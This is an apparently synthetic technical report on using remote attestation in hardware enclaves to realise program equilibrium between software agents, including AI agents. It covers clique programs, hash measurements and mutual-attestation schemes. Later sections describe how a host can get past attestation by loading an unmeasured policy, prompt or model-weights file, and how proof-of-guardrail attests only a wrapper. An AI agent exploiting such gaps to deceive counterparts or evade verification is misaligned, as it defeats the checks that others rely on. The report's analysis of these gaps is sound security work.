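# Remote attestation and the assumptions of program equilibrium

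## Program games and attested programs: the two settings

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory for games in which people leave their moves to computer programs, and each program can read the others' code before choosing a move. Some outcomes that ordinary game theory rules out then become stable, the best known being cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. In remote attestation, a procedure from computer security, a processor signs a statement of which program it is running, so that someone across a network can check the program without access to the machine.

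Program equilibrium assumes that programs can see one another's code, but two people running software on separate machines have no obvious way to arrange this. Remote attestation might provide one. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, listed trusted hardware alongside smart contracts among the technologies for delegating commitments to machines, including commitments that depend on the state of the world. Whether the hardware satisfies the theory's assumptions depends on the details of both.

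### A game for programs

The Prisoner's Dilemma has two players, and each of them either cooperates or defects. The payoffs in the running example are these, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

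In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz moved this game onto a computer. Each player writes a program in an agreed language and submits it to a shared machine, which runs all the programs. Each program outputs either an action in the original game, which this report calls the base game, or a probability for each action. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers share a computer, and each one's program instructs it whether to open that programmer's private disk space to the public. Both are better off if both open their space than if neither does, but each is best off if only the other does.

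If "cooperate" and "defect" were the only programs anyone could write, nothing would change. But Tennenholtz went back to a point that John von Neumann made in the 1940s about how computers store programs. A program is a list of instructions, and it is also a file, which other programs (or the program itself) can read and compare with other files. So a player can submit something like this:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN cooperate
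ELSE defect
```

P1 and P2 are the full texts of the two submitted programs. The clique program, which later papers call CliqueBot, cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else.

If both players submit the clique program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits any other program, the texts differ and the clique program defects. The deviator then gets 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so deviating lowers their payoff from 3 to at most 1. They can't get the payoff of 5, because that requires the other program to cooperate, and the clique program cooperates only with its own text.

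A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. It is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a larger game, the program game, in which the things to choose between are programs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give a current version of the definition. Write $\mathrm{run}(\pi \,\|\, \pi')$ for the action that program $\pi$ outputs when it receives program $\pi'$ as input. If the players submit $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the first player's payoff is

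$$U_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) = u_1\big(\mathrm{run}(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_2),\ \mathrm{run}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_1)\big),$$

where $u_1$ is that player's payoff in the base game, and likewise for the second player. The pair is a program equilibrium if no other program in place of $\pi_1$ raises $U_1$ and no other program in place of $\pi_2$ raises $U_2$.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in this larger game. If both programs defect without reading their input, neither player can gain by switching to a different program. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium of the base game in which players do not randomise is also an equilibrium outcome of the program game, reached by programs that ignore their inputs. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible in equilibrium but does not by itself ensure it.

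The clique program compares only the texts of programs, so it defects against a counterpart whose program differs by a single space. This makes it fragile in practice, since the players have to agree on every character. The fragility does not undermine the equilibrium argument, which requires every change in a program to appear in the text that the counterpart's program reads. If a player could change what their program does while the counterpart's program still read the old text, that player could again get the payoff of 5.

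Tennenholtz named program equilibrium, but Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988) and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) had already studied the same setting.

### How much the programs can sustain

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a special case of a theorem about all finite games. Stating it takes two definitions. A list of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if the players can produce it on average by some choice of actions, with each player free to randomise independently of the others. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold that player, supposing the player responds as well as possible. In symbols, for player $i$,

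$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i}),$$

where $s_i$ is what player $i$ does and $s_{-i}$ is what everyone else does. In the running example the minimax payoff is 1. The harshest thing a counterpart can do is defect for certain, and the best reply to that is to defect as well.

Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria yield exactly the feasible payoffs that give every player at least the minimax payoff. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games, which the same players play many times. In a repeated game, the threat of punishment in later rounds deters players from deviating. A program game is played only once, but a program can punish a deviation within that play because it reads the other players' programs before it acts.

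Tennenholtz's proof consists mostly of writing one program for every player to submit. The program contains a table that lists the action, possibly randomised, that each player should take if all the submitted programs match. For every pair of players $i$ and $j$, the table also lists the action $j$ should take to help hold $i$'s payoff down to $v_i$. When the program runs, it checks which player it is playing for and compares the other submitted programs with its own text. If they all match, it plays its player's agreed action. If player $i$'s program differs, it plays its player's action for punishing $i$.

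When everyone submits this text, the comparisons succeed and everyone gets the agreed payoff. When player $i$ alone submits something else, the other programs' comparisons fail and they play the punishing actions, so $i$ gets at most $v_i$, which is no better than the agreed payoff. Conversely, no equilibrium gives a player less than the minimax payoff. With two players, this is because each has a mixture of actions that secures this payoff against anything the other might do, and could always submit a program that ignores its input and plays that mixture, such as "always defect" in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

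The folk theorem allows a large set of payoffs, some of them unattractive. For example, suppose the players agree that the first always cooperates and the second cooperates half the time. The first player then averages 1.5 and the second averages 4. Both averages are above 1, so a program equilibrium exists with this result. The first player may well resent the terms, but as long as the second sticks to the agreed program, any other program brings the first at most 1. If the second player cooperates only a third of the time, the payoffs are 1 and about 4.33, the most the theorem allows the terms to favor the second player. A machine that implements the theorem would therefore make one-sided bargains enforceable as well as fair ones.

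### Two machines

The shared computer holds the files the players submitted and runs those same files, so no player can show one program and run a different one.

Now suppose the two players, Alice and Bob, each use their own machine. Alice can send Bob a file containing the clique program while her machine runs "always defect". Bob's clique program compares the file with itself, finds a match and cooperates, so Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 0. Bob can foresee this, so the equilibrium no longer holds. A file sent over a network is only the sender's claim about what their machine will run, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma the sender has an incentive to lie.

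Researchers who study conflict between AI systems have noticed the gap. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, ask why artificial general intelligences, AI systems with the full range of human abilities, might fight at a cost to all of them. One ground for optimism is that such systems could make copies of themselves for their counterparts to inspect. A reader asked how anyone would verify that a copy was genuine. A reply from the authors' side acknowledged that the case for optimism can sound stronger than it is if this difficulty is passed over. As far as its writer knew, no paper on open-source game theory (the study of games between programs that read each other) really discusses how an agent could get enough evidence that it has the other's actual code. The authors had assumed that very capable systems might find a way, but the reply admitted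 that they might equally find new ways to deceive each other.

More recent theory has not closed the gap. Duclaux and colleagues call full access to the opponent's code a strong assumption and let each program work from partial information. But in their model, that information is a function of the program the opponent actually submitted. It may be vague, but Alice cannot fake it, and somebody still has to build a mechanism that guarantees this.

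### How a processor vouches for a program

Attestation starts with an enclave, an isolated execution environment. Neither the rest of the machine, including its operating system, nor the person who administers it should be able to read or alter the enclave's memory. That person and the machine together are the host, which starts the enclave, passes messages in and out, and can stop it. In a program game, Alice or someone working for her normally hosts her enclave, so Bob has to treat the host as an opponent.

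The hardware for this is on the market. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) compare the main designs in *When Agents Handle Secrets*. Intel's SGX isolates selected parts of an application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and Arm's CCA does much the same on newer Arm chips. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the memory of graphics processors, which run large AI models. In a 2025 industry survey they cite, 18% of organisations had such technology in production and 57% were piloting or testing it. For software agents that deal with one another, Forough and colleagues find that several of the parts are mature enough for targeted use, but that no established framework joins them end to end.

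Suppose Bob wants to know what program is running in Alice's enclave. When Alice's machine loads the program, the processor computes a hash of it, called the measurement. A hash is a short string derived from the whole file, and nobody knows how to find a second file with the same string. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of how people build enclave software, describes the measurement as a hash of the enclave's initial code and data that uniquely defines its content. If Alice changes one line of the program, the measurement changes.

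Bob then sends a challenge, a random number that Alice could not have predicted. Without it, Alice could save a signed statement from a time when the machine was running the right program and resend it whenever somebody asked. If Bob's number comes back inside the signed statement, the processor signed after Bob chose the number, but the facts in the statement may be older than the signature. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, makes this distinction.

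The enclave then requests a quote from the processor, which is a statement containing the measurement, Bob's random number and any other data the program adds. The processor signs the quote with a key stored in protected hardware. Although Alice owns the chip, she must not be able to extract the key, because she could then use it to sign any statement. Birkholz and colleagues require this protection for many uses. The manufacturer issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to one of its genuine chips.

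In the last step, Bob or Bob's program checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, that the random number is correct, and that the measurement equals the one Bob expected. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the result of such checks as evidence that the remote system was launched with the approved software in a genuine protected environment. The strength of this evidence depends on the hardware and on how far one trusts its vendor.

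A quote can be valid even if Bob has no reason to trust the program it describes. In Intel's (2021) demonstration for its own chips, the quote verifies, but its contents show that the enclave was running in debug mode, which no production service should accept. Chips with outdated security patches can also produce valid quotes, with a warning attached. Bob also has to check which program the quote identifies, because the signature can be valid whether the measurement is of the clique program or of "always defect".

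In a program game, all of this has to happen in both directions, so Bob's enclave also answers a challenge from Alice. Each player examines the other while being examined.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, took a working AI agent through the procedure and then tried to cheat. They wrapped a developer's private agent in a public safety filter and loaded the wrapper into an enclave on Amazon's cloud. When they changed a line of the filter's code, the measurement failed to match in all 10 trials. When they altered a byte of the signed document, or the reply that the user saw, verification failed in all 100 trials of each kind. Producing a quote took about 98 milliseconds and checking one about 5. The agent and its filter ran 25% to 38% slower inside the enclave, and the larger machine this required cost 18.5 times as much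 per hour as a small ordinary one. (The large multiple flatters the problem a little: it is 19 cents against one.)

The changed line of code is the interesting case for a game theorist because it is exactly what Tennenholtz means by a deviation. The verifier caught it every time. These trials show that the software checks what it should, but none of them included an attack on the processor.

### Install and resume

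Attestation products differ in many ways that do not matter for the theory. *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, by Pass, Shi and Tramèr, describes what most of them have in common as an ideal machine. This model is the most exact description available of what attestation offers.

In the model, one manufacturer has a secret signing key and a matching public key that anybody can look up. Some parties own a processor from this manufacturer.

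- **Install.** The owner hands over a program. The processor sets up an enclave with empty memory and returns a fresh random identifier for it.
- **Resume.** The owner names an enclave and supplies an input. The processor runs the program on this input and on the enclave's stored memory, saves the updated memory, and returns the output with a signature.

The second operation in symbols, with $\mathrm{mem}$ for the stored memory and $\mathrm{msk}$ for the manufacturer's secret key, is

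$$(\mathrm{outp},\ \mathrm{mem}') = \mathrm{prog}(\mathrm{inp},\ \mathrm{mem}), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\mathrm{msk}}(\mathrm{idx},\ \mathrm{eid},\ \mathrm{prog},\ \mathrm{outp}).$$

The signature $\sigma$ covers the session identifier $\mathrm{idx}$, the enclave identifier $\mathrm{eid}$, the program and the output. In the model it covers the program itself, but in practice processors hash the program before signing.

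That list omits the input, the contents of the memory, and the number of times the owner has already called resume. Suppose Alice's program reads a message presented as Bob's and outputs "cooperate". Bob can verify that this program, running in this enclave, produced that output, but he cannot tell from the signature which message Alice gave it.

A program can make up for the omission by writing its input into its output. The agent of Jin and colleagues does this by hashing the input and the reply together and having the processor sign the hash along with the measurement. This works because the code is public, so Bob can check that the program always hashes the input it actually received. But the protection comes from that program's code, and the hardware doesn't provide it to programs that lack this step.

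The owner relays everything that goes into or out of the enclave. A remote user can set up an encrypted channel to the enclave, which prevents the owner from reading the messages or tampering with them. The owner still decides whether and when to call resume. In the model, the owner can also install any number of enclaves and resume each one many times.

Pass and colleagues use the model to build a protocol that closely resembles a program game, in which two parties compute a joint result from their private inputs. Both parties install the same program, except for an index that marks which side it is on. Each enclave draws a secret number and outputs one half of a key exchange, a standard method for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The processor signs this output. The parties swap the signed halves, and each checks that the other's signature belongs to the expected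 program with the opposite index. A party stops if this check fails. Otherwise, the enclaves encrypt their owners' inputs under the new key, exchange them, and each compute the result.

The protocol closely resembles the program in the proof of the folk theorem. Both use a shared text and an index, and neither goes ahead with anything that does not match. After a mismatch, Tennenholtz's program plays a punishing action in the base game, whereas this protocol ends, and whether that hurts the deviator depends on the base game's payoffs when nothing happens. Pass and colleagues prove that the protocol is secure if both parties own such a processor, by a demanding standard that allows for other protocols running alongside it. They show that if only one party owns one, security by this standard is impossible without some further trusted set-up. They also prove theorems about fairness, that is,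 whether one side can get its result and leave the other without one. These results depend on whether the processors contain trusted clocks.

The model assumes that memory stays private, programs run as written, and the secret key stays secret. The paper does not claim that any processor on sale meets these assumptions, and each manufacturer promises to defend against its own list of attacks.

### The assumptions and what attestation supplies

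Without a shared computer, six assumptions of the program game need a new basis. Tennenholtz states some of them outright and makes others in passing or in a footnote. The players choose their programs simultaneously, so nobody picks a program after seeing another player's. Each program receives the complete text of the others. The rules limit a program's input to the submitted files and its own index, and each program runs once.

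Every program halts. Tennenholtz's language guarantees this because it has no loops, and the paper requires halting for programs in other languages. A faulty program that fails to settle on an action earns its author a heavily negative payoff and everyone else a heavily positive one, so nobody has a reason to submit one. Duclaux and colleagues likewise admit only programs that are sure to finish. The machine also runs each program exactly as written, and all the outputs take effect in parallel. Tennenholtz remarks that the computer need not be the authority that carries out the chosen actions, but some authority must, and the theory assumes that it does.

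Attestation was not designed to meet these assumptions, and it meets some much better than others. It comes closest on faithful execution, which is what enclaves are for. On the code itself, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, notes that attestation ties a computation to a specific piece of code, but that the verifier must already know what that code is. According to *They don't care about this*, working out the right measurement from the source takes time and more expertise than most users have.

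| The theory assumes | Attestation supplies |
|---|---|
| Players choose their programs simultaneously | Nothing; the quotes travel as messages, and one can arrive before the other player has committed to a program |
| Each program receives the other's full code | A hash of the initial code and data |
| The rules fix every input | No control over inputs; the host provides them, and the signature leaves them out unless the program adds them |
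| Every program halts | No guarantee; the host can stop the enclave at any point |
| Programs run exactly as written | Yes, for as long as the isolation holds and the signing key stays secret |
| Outputs take effect as moves in the base game | A signed output, which the host can pass on or withhold and which someone else has to act upon |

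## A measurement in place of the counterpart's source code

In Tennenholtz's game, Bob's program receives the whole text of Alice's program. When the two programs run on separate machines, Bob's enclave receives a quote from Alice's, and the quote contains only a measurement of her program, which on Intel's SGX is a 256-bit hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the program. Bob's enclave also can't tell from the hash whether Alice's program resembles one that Bob knows, since changing a single character of a file completely changes its hash. Bob's enclave can do little with the measurement except compare it with another one.

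The clique program can work with a hash because it only checks whether two texts are equal. Programs that simulate their counterpart or prove theorems about it need the source itself.

### Comparing hashes instead of texts

For enclaves, the clique program becomes:

```
mine   = the measurement in my own report
theirs = the measurement in the counterpart's quote
IF the quote is valid AND theirs = mine THEN cooperate
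ELSE defect
```

If Alice and Bob both submit this program, the measurements match and each gets 3. If Alice submits a different program, Bob's enclave finds a mismatch and defects, unless the two programs happen to have the same hash, which is called a collision. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than 256-bit strings, but if the hash function is collision-resistant, nobody can find one with a feasible amount of computing. The equilibrium therefore holds in a slightly weaker sense than Tennenholtz's, in that profitable deviations exist but no player can find one.

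Bob needs full collision resistance because Alice may have written the shared program. She could search for two files with the same hash, an honest clique program and a program that always defects, and then propose the honest one to Bob. By brute force this takes around $2^{128}$ attempts, compared with $2^{256}$ for matching a given hash. SGX uses SHA-256, a standard hash function that scrambles each block of data in 64 steps. The best published collision attacks work only on shortened versions, with 35 steps for practical attacks and 37 for theoretical ones.

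A much weaker hash function than this would be enough for the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Alice could find a suitable collision with probability $\varepsilon$, her expected payoff from deviating would be at most $5\varepsilon + 1(1-\varepsilon) = 1 + 4\varepsilon$, which exceeds the 3 she gets from mutual cooperation only if $\varepsilon$ is above one half.

### How an enclave gets its own measurement

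On Tennenholtz's shared computer, a program can refer to its own text with the expression MY PROGRAM, which the computer fills in. An enclave has no such facility, and its author can't write the measurement into the code, because adding it changes the code and therefore the measurement. The author would need a string that equals the hash of the file containing it. The only known way to search for one is trial and error, which would take about $2^{256}$ attempts.

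The processor already has the program's measurement, though. *MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) describes how SGX computes it. The processor starts a hash when it creates the enclave. For each page of memory the host adds, the processor hashes the page's position and permissions, then its contents in 256-byte pieces. A final instruction completes the hash, and only then can the code run. From inside the enclave, the program can then execute the EREPORT instruction, which returns a report containing the program's own measurement. The host cannot substitute a different value, because the processor executes the instruction.

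The quote that Bob receives starts from the same kind of report. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) explains that a report carries an authentication code that only enclaves on the same machine can check. A special enclave supplied by Intel checks the code and replaces it with a signature that anyone can check. On AMD's chips, the first two versions of SEV support attestation only while the virtual machine is launching, whereas under SEV-SNP a running virtual machine can request a report at any time.

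### Two programs that name each other

Suppose Alice and Bob want to run different programs. Alice's program, A, might sell something that Bob's program, B, buys. Neither player wants to store the other's code, and each program should cooperate only with the other.

Even with full source code this looks impossible at first. If A contains the text of B in order to recognise it, and B contains the text of A, then each text contains itself and neither ever ends. Computability theory solved this problem long before anyone applied it to games. Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, uses a result that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Write $\varphi_e$ for the function that program $e$ computes. For any computable behaviour $f$ that takes a program text as an extra input, there is a program $e$ with

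$$\varphi_e = f(e, -),$$

that is, a program that behaves as if someone had handed it its own text. A version for several programs gives texts $a$ and $b$ with $\varphi_a = f_1(a, b, -)$ and $\varphi_b = f_2(a, b, -)$, so each program can use both texts. The trick is the one behind programs that print their own source code. Each program carries a compact template, and from it rebuilds the complete texts while running.

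The obvious approach with hashes has the same circularity. Alice writes the measurement of B into A. Bob then writes the measurement of A into B, which changes B's measurement, so the value in A is out of date. If Alice corrects it, A's measurement changes and Bob has to update B again. Engineers have found several ways to avoid this problem.

Tennenholtz's program for the folk theorem avoids the problem because every player submits the same text, in which the expression MY INDEX stands for the number of the player who submitted it. Imamura describes the equivalent for enclaves. Everyone loads the same image (the complete file that the processor measures), and each enclave receives a role when it starts. Each enclave uses its own measurement as the expected measurement of every other.

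If the role is just a setting, an enclave's host can lie about their index, which nobody can do on the shared computer. In the lopsided bargain described earlier, the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. If Alice is the first player but starts her enclave with Bob's index, both programs cooperate half the time. Her average rises to $(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25$, and every measurement still matches. The quote therefore has to include the role alongside the measurement, and Bob's program has to check that Alice's enclave has her role. As Imamura points out, Bob must also know from the source code that the program keeps its role fixed, acts on it and reports it correctly. A practical drawback is that every image contains the code for all the roles, so a change to one role changes the measurement for everybody.

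Chen and Zhang's MAGE framework allows the programs to differ. It relies on how SHA-256 processes a file from beginning to end, keeping only a short intermediate state. Anyone who has the state after the first part of a file, along with the rest of the file, can finish computing the hash without seeing the first part.

Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the intermediate states after hashing the programs A and B. The developers put both states into a small table $T = (s_A, s_B)$ and attach the same table to the end of both programs. The final measurements are

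$$m_A = \mathrm{finish}(s_A, T), \qquad m_B = \mathrm{finish}(s_B, T).$$

To recognise B, A reads $s_B$ from its own copy of the table and continues the hash over the table to get $m_B$. B finds $m_A$ in the same way. The table depends only on the code that precedes it, so the process is not circular. The real table also records how much data went into each state and where in memory the table sits. In Chen and Zhang's prototype, a table for 85 enclaves took up 62 kilobytes of memory in each enclave, and computing one measurement took about 21.7 microseconds.

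In *πRA*, Lanckriet, Busi and Devriese proved that MAGE is secure in an abstract model of attestation. Their proof exposed a caveat that Chen and Zhang had not mentioned. MAGE identifies programs but can't tell two running copies of the same program apart, which matters when a host starts more copies than the other player expects. *Cerisier* (2026), a logic for proving facts about attested programs, also models MAGE and notes that it requires the hash to have a particular algebraic structure, so it has to be adapted to each kind of processor.

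Imamura's method needs no special structure because it uses Kleene's theorem directly. Each enclave rebuilds the other's source code from its template and calculates the measurement that source should produce. A test pair grew from a 0.9-kilobyte template to 3.4 kilobytes per program. The method also gives each enclave more information than MAGE does, because each program contains the other's full source. MAGE's table lets a program recognise its counterpart without showing what the counterpart does, so a developer can join a group without revealing any code.

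Another option is to use a field in the quote that the host fills in at launch and that doesn't affect the measurement. Alice writes B's measurement into A's code, and Bob launches B with A's measurement in this field. A then checks both B's measurement and the field. If Bob entered a different value, A would read it in the quote and defect.

Any of these methods is enough to implement Tennenholtz's punishments in attested programs, because a program that can recognise the expected counterpart can play the agreed action against it and the punishing action against any other program.

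### Source code, builds and versions

A matching measurement shows that two programs are the same, but not what they do. Suppose Alice sends Bob an image and suggests that they both run it. If the image contains the instruction "the first player defects, the second cooperates", the measurements will match and Bob, as the second player, will get 0. Before submitting anything, Bob needs to read the source code and check that the image was built from it.

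Reproducible builds provide this second assurance. A build is reproducible if the same source always produces the same file, bit for bit. Bob can then build the program himself and calculate its measurement without relying on Alice or a software company. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible. As Imamura notes, the output can depend on the time of the build, the version of a library that was current that day, or the order in which a tool joined the pieces. The standard build tools for Amazon's enclaves generally don't produce reproducible builds, so Imamura had to replace them.

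Large companies find this difficult too. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed a service that processes WhatsApp messages with AI inside enclaves, for example to summarise them (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). It found that Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had made progress towards images that outsiders can reproduce but had not fully got there.

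An enclave can also do the rebuilding itself. In Imamura's test on Amazon's cloud, each of two small enclaves rebuilt the other's image and calculated its measurement in just under seven seconds, about a hundred times as long as hashing the source alone. Larger programs would take longer, and the enclave has to contain all the build tools. Alternatively, a separate enclave can build the image once and sign a statement that the source produced it. Anyone who relies on the statement has to trust the hardware that built the image.

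Reproducible builds don't help two players who run slightly different versions. Suppose Bob installs a security update that has no effect on how his program plays. His measurement changes, so both players' clique programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3. If the versions differ in one interaction out of ten, the average payoff falls to 2.8. Both players would like to ignore the difference, but they can't tell from a hash that it is harmless.

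One possible remedy, accepting any program signed by a particular developer, is easy because SGX quotes include the developer's identity. Chen and Zhang advise against it, because an old, compromised program from the same developer would also pass. The objection is stronger in a game, because if Alice is the developer, she can sign "always defect". A list of approved measurements is safer, but somebody has to inspect each new version and add it. If the list is inside the program, changing it also changes the program's own measurement. Imamura shows how to confine the effects of an update to the programs that depend on the updated one. This does not help two players whose programs name each other, because each program depends on the other and both must always update together.

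### Transparency maps and hidden deviations

So far the measurement has covered everything that determines a program's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues give a general way to analyse cases where it doesn't. In their model, a program receives a belief instead of its counterpart's text. The belief assigns a probability to each program the counterpart might be. A transparency map is the rule that turns the submitted program into this belief.

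Write $\tau_B(\pi)$ for the belief that Bob's program receives when Alice submits program $\pi$, and $\tau_A$ for the map in the other direction. If Alice submits $\pi_A$ and Bob submits $\pi_B$, their actions are

$$\mathrm{run}(\pi_A \,\|\, \tau_A(\pi_B)) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{run}(\pi_B \,\|\, \tau_B(\pi_A)).$$

With full transparency, $\tau_B(\pi)$ puts all its probability on $\pi$, and the model reduces to Tennenholtz's game. If $\tau_B$ gives the same belief for every program, Bob's program receives no information about Alice's. A measurement fits in between as a map that gives the same belief for all programs with the same hash. If the hash covers the whole program and nobody can find collisions, this comes very close to full transparency as far as telling programs apart is concerned. (It flatters the hash in another respect, since an enclave with a measurement can't write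 down the program it belongs to.)

Alice has undetectable deviations if she can change what her program does without changing what Bob's program receives. Precisely, for every program $\pi$ she might submit, every belief $\mu$ her program might receive, and every action $x$, there must be a program $\rho$ such that

1. $\tau_B(\rho) = \tau_B(\pi)$, so Bob's program can't distinguish $\rho$ from $\pi$, and
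2. $\mathrm{run}(\rho \,\|\, \mu) = x$, so $\rho$ plays $x$ when it receives $\mu$.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. "Pure" means that the players don't randomise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only such outcome is mutual defection, just as it would be if the programs couldn't see each other.

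To prove this, suppose that $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ form a program equilibrium in which Alice's program plays $a$ and Bob's plays $b$.

1. Let $\mu = \tau_A(\pi_B)$, the belief that Alice's program receives, and let $x$ be an action that gives Alice the highest payoff against $b$.
2. Since Alice has undetectable deviations, some program $\rho$ looks the same as $\pi_A$ to Bob's program and plays $x$ on input $\mu$.
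3. Suppose Alice submits $\rho$. Bob hasn't changed his program, so $\rho$ receives $\mu$ and plays $x$. Bob's program receives the same belief as before and still plays $b$. Alice's payoff is now $u_A(x, b)$.
4. Because $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ form an equilibrium, the switch can't have raised her payoff. Hence $u_A(a, b) \geq u_A(x, b)$, which is the most she can get against $b$. Her original action $a$ was already a best reply.
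5. The same steps with the players exchanged show that $b$ is a best reply to $a$. The pair $(a, b)$ is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

The other direction holds for the same reason as with full source code. Programs that ignore their input and play a pure Nash equilibrium of the base game form a program equilibrium whatever the maps reveal, because neither player can change the other's action by switching programs.

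Steps 1 to 4 use only Alice's undetectable deviations. If she has them and Bob doesn't, her action in any pure equilibrium must still be a best reply to his, so in the running example she defects. Bob then can't be cooperating, because he would get 0 and could secure at least 1 by submitting "always defect". Mutual defection is therefore the only pure equilibrium outcome left, even though only one player can deviate undetected.

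Partial information doesn't always have this effect. Duclaux and colleagues also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma with a library of eight programs and varied how much the signal reduced uncertainty about the counterpart. A program cooperated if it assigned enough probability to counterparts it would have cooperated with under full information. With a required probability of 80% and signals based on the programs' behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium. When programs demanded certainty, they cooperated only under full transparency. A fairly vague signal can thus support cooperation if it would reveal a switch to defection. A signal that specifies gigabytes of code exactly can still be useless if it omits the one line that decides whether to cooperate.

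### A measured framework with an unmeasured file

For many real programs, the measurement omits part of what determines their behavior. An enclave's image may contain a general interpreter, a program that reads instructions from a file and carries them out. The processor measures the interpreter when it loads the image, but Alice's host supplies the file afterwards, so the file doesn't affect the measurement. An AI agent often works like this, with a fixed framework that loads a policy file, a prompt (written instructions for a language model) or the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds).

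Alice's complete program is the pair $(L, f)$, where $L$ is the interpreter and $f$ is the file, but its measurement is $H(L)$. Bob's enclave receives the same value whether $f$ contains the clique program or the single instruction "defect". For any action $x$, some file makes the interpreter play $x$, so Alice can change her move without changing what Bob's enclave receives.

Strictly, the definition requires this freedom for every program Alice might submit, and she would not have it if she submitted an image that loads no files. But the proof uses the definition only at the program she actually submits, so no equilibrium can have Alice submitting the open interpreter and cooperating. Suppose both players run the interpreter with the clique program in the file. The measurements match and both cooperate, getting 3 each. If Alice replaces her file with "defect", her measurement stays the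 same, so Bob's program still cooperates and she gets 5. Letting the players randomise doesn't change this result, because replacing the file doesn't affect Bob's behaviour and defecting is better for Alice whatever he does.

This freedom hurts Alice. Bob can foresee the replacement, so he defects, and she gets a payoff of 1. She would do better if she could show that her image has no room for a hidden file. Bob has to check what the source code loads as well as what it does.

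Trail of Bits found that the WhatsApp service read configuration files after the processor had taken the measurement. Someone inside Meta could have added a setting that made the system load malicious code at startup, and the attestation would still have verified. A similar gap affected the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. A malicious host could have listed fake devices in them and used those devices to read memory that the enclave was supposed to protect.

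Meta fixed both problems before launch. It brought the hardware tables under the measured start-up process, so that tampering with them changes the measurement. It also limited what the configuration settings could contain and blocked the dangerous ones. In terms of the theorem, measuring the tables removes condition 1 of an undetectable deviation, because the altered program no longer looks the same. Restricting the settings removes condition 2, because an altered file can no longer produce any action its owner likes.

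Measuring the file restores cooperation in the running example too. The interpreter can copy the file into the enclave's memory, hash the copy, include the hash in its quote, and only then run that copy. Bob's enclave receives $H(L)$ and $H(f)$ and cooperates only if both match its own. If Alice swaps the file, $H(f)$ changes and she gets at most 1. The players can also build the file into the image, or put its hash in the field that the host fills in at launch, provided the interpreter refuses any file with a different hash.

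The hashing has to happen in code that Alice can't bypass. Imamura's demonstration for ordinary servers didn't meet this requirement, because each Python program hashed its own file and passed the hash for signing to software that imitated a security chip. Imamura acknowledges that even with a real chip, a valid signature would not have proved that the hash belonged to the running program. A real deployment would leave the hashing to a trusted part of the operating system.

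If the measurement also covers prompts and weights, its inconveniences apply to them too. Changing one word of a prompt then causes a mismatch. A company that regards its prompt as a trade secret can reveal only the hash, but then its counterpart doesn't know what the prompt instructs the model to do. At least some developers are already moving towards measuring prompts. NCC Group (2025), another firm that reviewed the WhatsApp service, examined proofs that cover the prompts of the service's language models as well as the enclave images.

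Bob can confirm that Alice runs the same model weights as he does and still not know what the model will do, because nobody can tell how a large model will behave by reading its weights. The players can avoid this problem by leaving the decision to ordinary code. If a short measured program compares the hashes and outputs the move itself, the model can handle the rest of the interaction without affecting the equilibrium.

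### What proof-of-guardrail attests

Jin and colleagues wrapped a private AI agent in a public safety filter. The processor measures only the wrapper, including the filter's code and settings, so the agent itself is unmeasured. The wrapper then loads the agent, and all the agent's inputs and outputs go through the wrapper.

A valid quote supports only the conclusion that this wrapper, with this filter, produced this reply to this input. It doesn't identify the agent or cover the language models behind the agent and the content filter, because in the experiments those models ran on outside services that the wrapper called over the internet. The public code shows which services the wrapper calls, but users have to decide whether to trust them.

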